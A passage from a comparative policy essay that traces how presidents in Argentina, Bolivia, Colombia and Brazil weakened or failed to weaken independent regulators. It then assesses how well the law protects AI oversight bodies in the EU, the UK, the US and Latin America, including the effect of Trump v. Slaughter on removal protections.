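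Petro later tried a narrower method. Decree 1091 of 16 October 2025 changed rules in the wholesale electricity market and, according to FEDe Colombia, the foundation that challenged it, set deadlines for CREG to rewrite its own regulations. The foundation asked for an urgent suspension. In April 2026, six months after the decree, the Consejo de Estado (2026) admitted the lawsuit but asked the government to respond before it decided on a suspension, according to the foundation's press release, *Consejo de Estado admite demanda contra decreto de energía del Gobierno* (2026). Telling a regulator what to write and by when may be easier to defend in court than taking over its functions, because the regulator still signs the rule.

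Colombia's courts can't protect the country's regulatory commissions from Congress, because the Constitutional Court recognised in *C-048/24* (2024) that the legislature may create, change or abolish them.

In July 2026 Adriana Jiménez, who has more than 26 years' experience in public policy, was named CREG's executive director for 2026–27 (Colorado (2026), *Adriana Jiménez será directora ejecutiva de la Creg en el periodo 2026-2027*). Abelardo De la Espriella succeeded Petro the next month. He had already named the head of the national grid operator as energy minister, which Lopez (2026), in *Colombia's Grid Chief Named Mining and Energy Minister*, saw as a technocratic and investor-friendly choice. The new government may treat CREG more gently, though Argentina's experience is a reason not to assume so.

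### Brazil: pressure without a majority

Brazil's eleven federal regulatory agencies have directors with fixed terms, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. In 2004, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's first government sent Congress a bill that would have moved the power to award concessions from the agencies to ministries, but Congress never passed it. A Senate bill on the agencies became law in June 2019, early in the presidency of the right-wing Jair Bolsonaro. It limited directors to a single five-year term and barred people who had recently held senior political posts from the job. Bolsonaro signed the law but vetoed a clause that would have required the president to choose directors from a selection committee's shortlist.

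*Reforming the regulatory reform* used data from key people in all eleven agencies to compare them before the law and a year after it took effect. It found that they had improved how they regulate and suggested that this could make them more credible. The comparison mostly concerns procedures, and one year is too short to judge whether the law protected the agencies from a president.

Bolsonaro was already testing the agencies' autonomy in January 2020, when the electricity regulator, Aneel, was considering an end to subsidies for people who generate their own solar power. He announced that they would not be charged. Jornal do Tocantins reported him as saying that the agencies were autonomous "but not sovereign" and that he was discussing nominations for new directors. Congress settled the dispute in January 2022 with a law that kept the benefits for existing users and phased in charges for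 new ones. Legislators, who are entitled to make the decision, took it from Aneel, and the president did not settle it alone.

The clearest test came at the health regulator, Anvisa, headed by Antonio Barra Torres, a retired admiral and doctor whom Bolsonaro had appointed. Critics had worried about officers in civilian posts, and his background suggested he would be loyal to Bolsonaro. In December 2021 Anvisa authorised Covid-19 vaccines for children aged 5 to 11, and Bolsonaro publicly questioned its motives. Barra Torres replied with an open letter asking him to produce evidence of wrongdoing or retract. Bolsonaro couldn't dismiss him, and he served until December 2024, two years into Lula's next presidency. An appointee's background is therefore an unreliable guide to how they will behave once a fixed term protects them.

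The Barra Torres case doesn't show that other agencies were equally secure. According to research cited by Yesilkagit and colleagues, Bolsonaro's government undermined environmental and financial regulators to concentrate power in the executive. The main federal environmental enforcement body never had Anvisa's protection, since the president can replace its head at will. The record in finance is mixed, because Bolsonaro also signed the 2021 law that gave the central bank's governors fixed terms.

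Brazil's regulatory agencies probably outlasted governments of left and right because no president could assemble the votes to remove them and many legislators had reasons to keep them. Since the first agencies opened in the 1990s, no president's party has held even a quarter of the seats in the Chamber of Deputies. Senators confirm the agencies' directors, and they would lose that influence over appointments if ministries took back the agencies' functions. That motive is inferred, and senators who value the agencies as a source of posts may also weaken them by trading those posts.

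By 2026 the agencies' main complaint was about money, as their shrinking budgets and the campaign against Lula's veto show. Brazil's fragmented Congress has kept the agencies open but has not ensured that they can afford inspections.

### Which obstacles worked

| Country | What protected the regulators | Who attacked, and how | Who could have stopped it | What was left by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
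| Argentina | 1992 laws: five-member boards, staggered terms | Kirchner, Fernández and Milei: administrators, extended by decree; merger by law in 2024 | Congress, which authorised the 2020 takeover and the merger | One regulator in the Energy Secretariat, led by a former administrator |
| Bolivia | Laws; Senate shortlists; fixed terms | Morales: two decrees in 2009 | An opposition Senate, bypassed; a Constitutional Tribunal without a quorum | Authorities under ministries |
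| Colombia | Tariff powers granted by Congress; experience rules | Petro: Decree 227 (2023), Decree 1091 (2025) | Council of State, which suspended the first and has yet to rule on the second | Commissions with their powers, but a history of empty seats |
| Brazil | Fixed terms; Senate confirmation; 2019 general law | Bolsonaro: public pressure, nominations; budget cuts under several presidents | Senate and a fragmented Congress | All eleven agencies, with less money |

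Courts protected regulators' independence where the president had exceeded the law and a judge could act before the damage was done, as in Colombia in 2023. In Bolivia there was a good legal argument but no working tribunal to hear it. In Argentina the legal argument was weaker because Congress had authorised the interventors. Courts could also do little once a legislature changed the law.

A fragmented legislature protected regulators in Brazil but not in Argentina, where Milei's party was also far from a majority. In Brazil, the agencies' founding laws were already in force, and the 2004 bill died. In Argentina, a decree had already replaced the boards, and a divided Congress found it just as hard to restore them. A fragmented legislature therefore protects a regulator only if the president can't act first and leave Congress to reverse the change.

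Business support was less dependable. Energy associations objected to Petro's decree, but the government rejected nearly all their comments, and a lawsuit by two citizens overturned the decree. In Argentina, companies had less reason to defend the boards once an interventor was raising the tariffs they charged. Yesilkagit and colleagues warned that firms differ in how much they value a regulator's independence. A firm's support can also change when the government changes.

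Professional support helped most when it was visible to the public. Barra Torres could defy a president over vaccines partly because many doctors and parents supported him. Tariff decisions rarely attract that kind of attention.

### Did ideology matter?

Four of these presidents were on the left (Kirchner, Fernández, Morales and Petro) and two were on the right (Milei and Bolsonaro). Six presidents from four countries are too few to show that the left attacks regulators more often. Left-wing presidents also governed much of the region in these years, and the regulators were by-products of privatisations that the left had opposed.

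Ideology affected what presidents wanted from a regulator more than whether they wanted to control it. Fernández and Petro wanted lower bills, while Milei wanted tariffs that covered costs, but all three preferred to decide through people who answered to them. Under the credible commitment argument, Milei would have restored independent boards quickly because he needed private investors. His government took more than two years, and the new board's head had been one of the interventors.

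Ferro and Roitman offer a different explanation, that regulators did well in countries that kept both democracy and a stable economy, such as Chile, Brazil and Colombia, and badly where the economy was unstable, as in Argentina. Bolivia is their exception, since its economy was doing well and they attribute the change there to a turn towards socialism. This account fits the four cases better than ideology alone does. High inflation makes tariffs an urgent problem for any government, because freezing them hurts the companies and raising them angers voters. But Ferro and Roitman say they know of no formal analysis even of the correlation, and they note that bad tariff policy can itself destabilise an economy. Argentina's frozen tariffs led to large subsidies, which added to the deficits that made the country unstable.

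### What four cases can't show

This section covers these four countries because their regulators lost independence or nearly did. It leaves out countries where no president tried to take that independence away, so the even split between regulators that lost it and regulators that kept it does not indicate the odds across the region. Studying Uruguay or Costa Rica might show that calm politics matters more than any of the obstacles above.

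The cases also differ in too many ways at once. Colombia had both an active court and a Congress that Petro did not control, so its commissions might have survived without the court's help. Bolivia lacked a working tribunal, had a popular president and had just adopted a new constitution, any of which might have been enough to end the superintendencies. Comparing countries suggests which explanations are worth testing but can't separate them, whereas comparing eight Mexican agencies partly could.

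The sectors also differ. The Argentine and Colombian cases mostly concern energy, where prices affect every household. The Bolivian decrees covered nearly everything, and Brazil's strongest example involves vaccines. An energy regulator that stayed independent through a price shock has passed a harder test than a regulator in a less contentious field.

Brazil is the case most likely to mislead, because its agencies have survived presidents who disliked them, but none of those presidents had a disciplined majority in both chambers. Mexico's regulators also had a respectable record until 2018, under presidents who lacked such a majority.

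## AI oversight bodies and what protects them in law

Brazil's regulatory agencies are based on ordinary laws, and they have lasted because no president could get the votes to repeal them. Most AI oversight bodies have weaker legal protection. The British and American governments set up their AI testing institutes without passing a law, and many AI regulators proposed elsewhere exist only in bills.

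How vulnerable an AI oversight body is to a hostile majority depends mainly on who created it, who appoints and dismisses its head, how it is funded, and what legal act would abolish it. None of the bodies below has the constitutional rank that COFECE and IFT had.

### Latin American bills on the European model

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the main model for legislators in Latin America. It sorts AI systems by risk and requires each member state to name authorities to enforce its rules. In *The Rise of AI Authorities?*, Saverino, Trigo Kramcsák and da Rosa Lazarotto (2026) ask whether Latin American countries are copying the supervisory arrangements too. They see the main choice as giving AI oversight to an existing data protection authority or founding a specialised agency. They expect legislatures to repeat what they did with data protection, passing broad statutes on the European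 model, which local budgets and administrative capacity then reshape.

An existing authority that takes on AI oversight has staff, fixed terms and some reputation, but it brings its old disputes with the government. A new agency has to get its first budget and board from the government it may later have to contradict.

Brazil's Senate passed the country's main AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, which set up a special committee in 2025. If the deputies amend the text, it goes back to the Senate. The Senate's version would create a national system of AI regulation coordinated by the data protection authority, the ANPD, while sector regulators such as Anvisa keep responsibility for AI in their own fields.

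Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, gained legal rank in stages. In 2018 President Michel Temer vetoed the authority that Congress had written into the data protection law, because the constitution lets only the president propose a law creating an executive body. He then created it himself, inside the presidency. It became a separate public entity in 2022, and in September 2025 President Lula issued a provisional measure turning it into a regulatory agency like the eleven others. The president nominates its five directors, the Senate confirms them for fixed terms, and the president cannot dismiss them at will.

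Brazil's AI coordinator would start with roughly the protection that let Barra Torres defy Bolsonaro over vaccines. Like Brazil's other agencies, it would depend on a federal budget that the government can freeze. An authority that has to test AI systems needs computers and well-paid engineers, and Brazil's agencies have made their deepest cuts outside salaries.

**Chile.** President Gabriel Boric's government introduced an AI bill in May 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies sent it to the Senate in 2025. A new data protection agency would enforce it. Congress created the agency by a separate law in December 2024, and it was due to start work in December 2026. On paper, this agency has the strongest protection of the three. The president needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate to appoint each of its three council members, and only the Supreme Court can remove them.

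Mexico's competition and telecoms regulators had the same two-thirds rule for appointments, which worked while several parties shared the Senate. Chile's right-wing president, José Antonio Kast, took office in March 2026 and inherited both the agency and the bill from a left-wing government, which is the situation the theory of political insurance describes. But the agency exists under an ordinary law, so the two-thirds rule protects its members better than the agency itself.

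Mexican legislators have introduced dozens of AI initiatives since 2020, but Congress had passed no general AI law by the end of 2025. Some initiatives proposed an ethics council, others a new agency, and others an amendment giving the federal Congress express power to legislate on AI. In early 2024 Ricardo Monreal, then a senator, introduced a bill that named IFT as the AI authority. López Obrador proposed abolishing IFT at about the same time.

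The abolitions left no obvious independent body to oversee a future Mexican AI law. The usual European-style choice is a data protection authority, but in Mexico the anti-corruption ministry has taken over that work from the information commission, INAI. The telecoms regulator, the CRT, is inside the government's digital agency, ATDT. The president appoints and dismisses the heads of both the ministry and ATDT. Congress could still create a separate body by statute, as it did with the competition authority, but no trade obligation on AI oversight is as specific as those that probably limited the losses in competition and telecoms.

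Saverino and colleagues note that legislators amended or adopted some of the bills they discuss before their article came out. They also doubt that the AI Act can serve as a universal template, because it is complex and expensive to run. They expect it to spread more through imitation than through its direct legal force. A Latin American congress that copied the Act's risk categories and supervisory authorities would still lack the layer of EU law that stops a national majority from repealing them.

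### The EU AI Office

The European Commission created the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, months before the AI Act became law. The Office is part of the Commission's digital department and is funded from the EU budget. The Commission appoints its director and can reassign them, as it can any senior official.

Under the AI Act, only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses. It does so through the Office. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

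The law protects these powers much better than it protects the Office. The Commission could merge the Office into another unit with a new decision. To remove the powers, it would have to propose a new regulation and win a majority in the European Parliament and the votes of at least 55 per cent of member governments, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. Parliament and the governments can't normally start the process themselves. A hostile majority in one country, like the one that abolished COFECE, could therefore do very little.

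The protection fails when the main European institutions agree. The Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, and they took effect on 27 July 2026, which is quick for EU legislation. They postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The amendments left the AI Office in place, but they show that a broad coalition can rewrite the Act before most of it has applied.

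The EU AI Office is secure against national governments, but it is not independent in the sense that COFECE was. The AI Act requires national authorities to work independently and impartially, whereas the Office answers to commissioners, who can direct its work and also want European AI companies to grow. When governments in Spain and Germany took tariff powers from their energy regulators, the Commission opened cases against both and took Germany to court. If commissioners told the Office to treat a company leniently, no equivalent body would be monitoring for this, although someone could sue the Commission for failing to act.

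### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK government set up the AI Security Institute without an act of Parliament. It began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million, became the AI Safety Institute that November, and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff are civil servants, its budget comes from the department's, and ministers decide who runs it. It has no legal power to demand access to developers' models, so it has tested them by agreement.

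The British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and shifted its stated focus towards crime and national security. It did this by announcement, and it could close the institute about as easily, because British ministers can reorganise their own departments without a vote.

Labour ministers said in 2024 that they would make the institute a statutory body at arm's length from the department, but they had introduced no bill by the end of 2025. A statute would protect the institute less than it might elsewhere, because a British government with a Commons majority can usually repeal one. It would still make closing the institute slower and more public, and could give it a legal right to test models.

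The institute's weak legal position has advantages. Ministers could set it up in months, pay technical staff more than normal civil service rates, and change its work as models changed. A statutory regulator might have taken years to open, with powers Parliament had designed for the models of 2023.

### The American testing centre and the bills to replace it

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in November 2023, after an executive order from President Joe Biden. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and redirected it towards standards and security. CAISI tests models under agreements with developers. The Commerce Department chooses its head and funds it from NIST's budget, and a later Commerce Secretary could close it.

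The people in charge changed the names and purposes of both the British and the American institute within a year of a change of government. Both institutes survived, so a count of closures would not reflect these changes.

A June 2026 House Republican draft, the Great American AI Act, would give CAISI a statutory basis. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft borrows text from an older bipartisan bill. The Commerce Secretary would appoint a director to oversee evaluations of American AI systems and those of competitors. If the draft became law, closing CAISI would require an act of Congress, but the director would have no protection from the Secretary, who could also leave the job vacant.

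Three other proposals go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in Transformer, a publication on AI policy.

- **The FRONTIER Act** began as a bipartisan House bill on 23 July 2026, sponsored by three Republicans and three Democrats, as Rep. Jay Obernolte's office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists them. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) summarises that version: duties that grow with the size of the developer, independent audits, incident reports, and uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Lori Trahan, one of the Democrats, later revised it. The revised bill sets no binding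 federal safety standards and would leave stronger state laws in force.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. In Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, published before the bill, the senator had called for independent monitors inside AI companies and for a law that makes all of them accept monitoring.
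- **The SAFE AI Act** is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended harm that their models do to third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

None of the following proposals in the US Congress is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September. Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Reuters, relayed by Stan, 2026, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce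 Committee, set out six principles for governing the most advanced models (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*). Her framework includes a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

Placing the regulator in the Commerce Department affects its independence more than most of the differences between the bills do. The Commerce Secretary is a cabinet member whom the president can dismiss at will and whose job is to promote American business. A regulator there would resemble Mexico's new competition authority, which is under the Economy Ministry. Until June 2026, Congress could instead have created a commission whose members the president could dismiss only for cause.

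### Trump v. Slaughter: the majority

Congress used that model in 1914 for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices. Its five commissioners served staggered seven-year terms, no more than three could come from one party, and the president could dismiss one only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the removal rule after President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed a commissioner, and Congress later created dozens of similar bodies.

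In March 2025 Donald Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and the lower courts sided with her because of the 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court overruled that precedent in *Trump v. Slaughter*, ruling for Trump by six votes to three.

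Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, starts from the constitution's text, which gives "the executive Power" to one president, who must ensure that the laws are faithfully executed. Nobody can do that alone, so other officials exercise the president's power on the president's behalf. Roberts argues that voters can hold the president accountable for what those officials do only if the president can dismiss them. He adds that the framers considered and rejected putting a council in charge of the executive, partly because a group can hide who is to blame.

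The US constitution doesn't mention removal, apart from impeachment, so much of the case for the president's power to remove officials depends on history. In 1789 the first Congress debated a clause saying that the president could remove the heads of the new departments. It deleted the clause because it might suggest that Congress was granting the power, and replaced it with wording that assumed the president already had it. In 1926, in *Myers v. United States*, the Supreme Court relied on that decision to strike down a law requiring the Senate's consent before a president could dismiss a postmaster.

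*Humphrey's Executor* made an exception for the FTC because the Court found that the agency exercised "no part of the executive power" and merely helped Congress and the courts. Roberts argues that later rulings had already undone this reasoning. The Court came to treat writing binding rules and suing companies as executive work, and in 1988 it conceded that even the FTC of 1935 would now count as executive to some degree. The modern FTC enforces about 80 statutes, writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues for penalties that can reach billions of dollars.

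The majority says Congress's ninety years of reliance on the precedent do not justify keeping it, because Congress had no right to rely on a power the constitution gives to the president. Roberts also doubts that protecting officials from removal makes them neutral experts, since an agency free of the president may become more obedient to Congress. He rejects Slaughter's proposed test of whether a restriction on removal is reasonable, because it would let Congress take the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Justice Department out of the president's control.

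### Trump v. Slaughter: the dissent and the concurrence

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, argues instead that because the constitution does not say how officials leave office, Congress and the president can settle the matter by law, as they had done for well over a century. In her view, the first Congress decided only that the president could remove department heads without its permission, and left open whether a statute could limit that power. Roberts replies that the two questions are the same, because Congress cannot restrict a power that comes from the constitution.

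Sotomayor's second argument is that the government had relied on the 1935 ruling. Within weeks of it, the House amended the bill creating the National Labor Relations Board to include the protection the Court had just approved. More than a dozen presidents worked with agencies of this kind. Congress gave these agencies broad powers because it expected them to have some independence from the White House, and the new ruling lets them keep those powers without that independence.

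Sotomayor's dissent argues that at-will removal also weakens a regulator's other legal protections. A president who can dismiss members at will can get around a rule on party balance by dismissing everyone from the other party. Fixed terms last only as long as the president wants, and enough dismissals could reduce a commission to its chair. Sotomayor points out that the FTC had only two commissioners left. Mexico's presidents had to wait for a term to end or a commissioner to resign before they could exploit an empty seat, but an American president can now also create the vacancy.

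Justice Neil Gorsuch voted with the majority but shares part of this worry. In a separate opinion, he observes that Congress gave independent agencies lawmaking and judicial powers as well as executive ones, and that the president now controls all of these powers. Congress can delegate power by a simple majority, but reclaiming it may take two thirds of both chambers because a president is likely to veto the bill. Gorsuch proposes that courts limit what Congress may delegate.

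That asymmetry would apply to an AI regulator. If the U.S. Congress gives the Commerce Department power to block model releases, a president who likes the power can veto its repeal. The regulator could then last a long time without any independence. Mexico had the reverse problem, because Mexico's Congress abolished regulators that had kept some independence.

Roberts's case for accountability resembles the Mexican coalition's complaint that nobody had elected the commissioners. Mexico's coalition had to amend the constitution, whereas in the United States six judges ended the protection. Congress cannot restore it by passing another law. That would take a new ruling or a constitutional amendment, which requires two thirds of both chambers and three quarters of the states. Courts were sometimes the regulators' best defence in Colombia and Mexico, but their help depends on what the judges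 think the constitution requires.

### Why the Federal Reserve is different

The majority said its ruling should not be read as deciding the position of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. On the same day, the Court ruled in *Trump v. Cook* on Trump's attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over alleged conduct before her appointment. It refused, by five votes to four, to let the dismissal take effect while the case continued (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*).

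Roberts, again writing for the majority, said the government's reading of "cause" "would in effect transform the Federal Reserve's for-cause protection into at-will employment" (quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Allows Federal Reserve Governor To Remain In Office*, 2026). To remove a governor, a president needs a substantial cause and must give the governor notice and a chance to respond, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey’s Executor Overturned*.

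The majority relied on history to conclude that the Federal Reserve does not exercise executive power, according to a summary of the opinion by the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The majority compared it to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and which no president fully controlled. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that the Federal Reserve plainly does exercise executive power. Sotomayor makes a related point in *Slaughter*, noting that the Federal Reserve can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day, a power much like the FTC's.

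*Cook* did not fully settle whether the governors' protection is constitutional. The Court was ruling on a temporary request, and the government had not argued that the protection was unconstitutional. Even so, the majority's answer to Thomas makes its view fairly clear. Some summaries overstate the ruling, including the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), which describes the Court as having upheld the protection.

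An AI regulator could hardly use this exception, because it has no predecessor from the 1790s. The exception fits a wider pattern, since the governments of Mexico and Bolivia also interfered least with central banking or bank supervision.

### What Congress could still give an AI regulator

*Slaughter* covers officials who exercise executive power, but the majority declined to say exactly where that power ends. Roberts writes that Congress may create independent agencies to assist it with its own functions, and powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may count as such assistance.

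An AI body that tested models and reported the results to Congress, without writing rules, issuing orders or suing anyone, might lawfully have members whom the president could not dismiss. Congress almost certainly could not give the same protection to a body with the power to block a release or fine a developer. It might therefore assign testing to a protected office and let a department decide how to respond to the results. The president could ignore the office's findings but would have more trouble suppressing them.

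The idea is untested, and Sotomayor's dissent gives a reason for caution: it lists the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the agencies the ruling may affect. A testing body would also need access to models. If it could compel a company to hand one over, a court might decide that it was acting against private parties, which the majority treats as executive work.

A second possibility depends on the official's rank. The Court did not decide whether Congress may protect "inferior officers", who work under a superior such as a cabinet secretary, from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service notes that older rulings allow this for those with limited duties and no policymaking role. The director of a testing centre like CAISI might fit that description better than the head of a regulator that licenses models. Oddly, the less important official would then have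 the safer job, and courts may eventually use the reasoning in *Slaughter* to remove this exception too.

Congress can also make rules for how an agency decides. The Congressional Research Service suggests a quorum, or a supermajority vote that would require the consent of at least one member from the minority party. It acknowledges that such rules could slow an agency down or stop it. COFECE's loss of the powers that required five votes suggests that stopping is the more likely outcome when a president dislikes the agency. An American president could get the same result faster by dismissing members. The National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum when Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025, and it went most of that year without one.

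A quorum rule is useful against a president who wants the agency to act, but it does not help when a president opposes regulating AI and wants the agency to do nothing. For that case, Congress would do better to write duties that apply without a decision by the regulator and that a court could enforce, such as a requirement that developers publish test results by a fixed date.

The Senate has to confirm the heads of major agencies and can refuse a loyalist, but it can't stop the president from removing a good appointee. Staff are also losing protection against dismissal. Gorsuch cites a 2026 rule that moved tens of thousands of additional posts into a category without the usual safeguards. An AI regulator would find its technical staff the hardest to replace.

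An AI regulator's funding may be easier to protect than its officials. In 2024 the US Supreme Court upheld the funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote in Congress. An AI regulator could have a similar arrangement or charge developers fees. Independent funding keeps Congress from cutting off an agency's money in the annual budget, but it does little when the agency's own head doesn't want the money. In February 2025 the bureau's acting head declined to request its next transfer.

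States have more freedom, because *Slaughter* interprets the federal constitution's rules on the president. New York's law on advanced AI, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, places an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. A state legislature could go further and create an independent commission if the state's constitution allowed it. Congress could still take away the commission's work by overriding the state law it enforced. DLA Piper thought the June 2026 draft could override three state laws on developers of the most advanced models. The three bills before Congress in December would leave stronger state laws in place.

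### The bodies compared

The table gives the position for each body or proposal, with the stage that each bill had reached by the date shown.

| Body or proposal | Who created or proposed it | Who appoints and dismisses its head | Money | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | European Commission, by decision, January 2024; powers from the AI Act | Commission | EU budget | A Commission decision for the Office; a new EU regulation for its powers |
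| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers, 2023 | Ministers and senior civil servants | Department's budget | A ministerial decision |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce Department, 2023; renamed 2025 | Commerce Department | Standards institute's budget | A decision by the Commerce Secretary |
| The same centre with a statutory basis | House draft, June 2026 | Commerce Secretary | Congress, through the department | An act of Congress |
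| Regulator in the Commerce Department | FRONTIER and MONITOR bills and SAFE AI draft; none law by 4 December 2026 | The president could dismiss the head, directly or through the Secretary | Congress, unless a bill adds fees | An act of Congress, which the president could veto |
| Brazil's ANPD as AI coordinator | Bill 2338/2023; Senate passed it in December 2024, Chamber committee in 2025 | President nominates and Senate confirms; no dismissal at will | Federal budget, which the government can freeze | An ordinary law |
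| Chile's data protection agency as AI enforcer | Government bill, May 2024; with the Senate from 2025 | President, with two thirds of the Senate; Supreme Court removes | National budget | An ordinary law |
| Mexico | Dozens of initiatives; no general AI law by the end of 2025 | President, if the work goes to ATDT or a ministry | Federal budget | An ordinary law, or a reorganisation within the executive |

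## How far the Latin American record applies to AI oversight

The British and American testing institutes date from 2023 and the EU AI Office from 2024, so their history is too short to show how such bodies cope with a hostile majority. Latin America has much longer experience, but with electricity tariffs, mergers and public records. That experience applies to AI oversight only where the same causes are present. Each similarity or difference matters if it would make an AI oversight body easier or harder to weaken than a telecoms or energy regulator.

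### What AI oversight has in common with the older regulators

Mexico's regulators lost specialists when López Obrador cut their pay. AI oversight bodies pay less than private companies from the start. Lobato (2026) reports in *ANPD terá centro de IA e reforça estrutura para fiscalizar novas tecnologias* that Brazil's data protection agency, the ANPD, is setting up an AI centre so that its staff can analyse AI systems whether or not Congress passes an AI law. On 1 December 2026 the agency opened the job of running its security incidents unit to outside candidates, at about R$14,400 a month. That is roughly half what a private company pays an information security manager, according to Queiroz (2026) in *ANPD abre ao mercado comando da área que investiga vazamentos de dados*.

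People who can test the most advanced models are even scarcer. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the staff of the companies building the models. A pay cap, or a ban on later industry jobs like Mexico's ten-year rule, would probably make an AI regulator lose staff faster than COFECE did.

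Like Latin American regulators, AI oversight bodies depend on a legislature or ministry for money, which makes them easier to weaken. Brazil's cuts fell mainly on non-salary spending, and similar cuts would leave a testing institute with staff but too little computing power.

The third likeness is that their decisions can get in the way of a government's main goals. López Obrador moved first against the energy regulators because he had plans for Pemex and CFE, and mostly just let IFT decline because he cared less about the sector it regulated. Governments that treat AI as a source of growth and national power would see an AI regulator much as he saw the energy regulators. *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* (Branch, 2026) gives an early example. Days after the ruling that let the president dismiss its members at will, the FTC issued a policy statement on AI that closely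 tracked the administration's agenda. The statement asserted that the commission's founding law could override some state AI laws, although that law has no express clause saying so. Trump had dismissed the two Democratic commissioners more than a year earlier, so the commission might have issued the same statement without the ruling.

### Where AI differs

**National security.** A government that relies on model testing for its own defence is less likely to close the testing body than Mexico was to close its telecoms regulator, but it will want to direct the testers and keep their results secret. The British and American institutes both survived a change of government, with a new name and more emphasis on security. Nuclear safety may be the nearest precedent, since experts there also regulate a technology that governments guard closely. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent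 agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports that critics of *Trump v. Slaughter* fear a president could now use the ruling against the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

An AI regulator would oversee a few very rich firms. This differs from IFT's situation in degree, because IFT also faced two dominant companies, América Móvil and Televisa. AI developers have an extra advantage because outsiders can't examine a model properly without their help. Kalkar and colleagues cite reports of developers limiting evaluators' access and allowing very little time for tests. They also describe a draft bill that Anthropic floated in Congress, under which the government would act only against an imminent catastrophe that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. With so few firms to regulate, a government can also deal with them directly, through voluntary agreements, and decide that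 it doesn't need a regulator. Rich firms might defend a regulator against an arbitrary government, but Argentina's gas companies had little reason to defend their regulator's board while a government administrator was raising their tariffs. On balance, the firms' wealth and small number make an AI regulator easier to weaken.

An interruption that a competition authority could absorb would do much more damage to an AI regulator, because AI changes so quickly. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between releases at leading laboratories at about two months. COFECE, Mexico's competition authority, went about fifteen months without its fifth commissioner, long enough for seven new models at that pace. Rebuilding a regulator is also slow. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) predicts that a new American agency would take years to create and that its rule-making would lag behind technical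 progress even then. Rapid change also gives legislatures legitimate reasons to rewrite the regulator's mandate, which a hostile majority could use as a pretext.

**Few AI investors need a neutral regulator.** A company that buys a power grid needs to trust whoever sets its tariffs for the next thirty years. An AI developer sells to many countries and sets its own prices, so a government that weakens its AI regulator frightens away little investment, and some investors would welcome the change. Smaller developers that fear favouritism, insurers and companies that buy AI systems have more reason to want an impartial regulator, but they are less organised. This makes an AI regulator easier to weaken, though perhaps not by as much as credible commitment theory implies, because Pavón Mediano found no link between privatisation and legal independence in Latin America. The gentler treatment of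 central banks is better evidence that investors matter.

Mexico's coalition controlled every vote it needed to amend the constitution. In the United States, the president's veto would often make it harder to abolish a regulator, but the president can control one more easily than in Mexico by dismissing its heads. Britain's AI Security Institute is easier to close than any of the Mexican bodies, while the EU's powers over general-purpose models are much harder for one country's majority to remove.

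Mexico's 2024 vote is a poor guide to how AI bodies elsewhere would end. The years before it are a better one, because leaving seats empty, freezing budgets and appointing allies require little or no legislation in any of these systems.

### A stress test

A hypothetical AI board has seven members, and one term ends each year. Four members make a quorum. Ordinary decisions need a majority of those present, and major ones, such as blocking the release of a model, need five votes. When the board is full, a hostile government takes office and appoints nobody.

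To show what happens before the board stops working, the table also assumes that each member has a 0.8 probability of supporting a given major decision, independently of the others.

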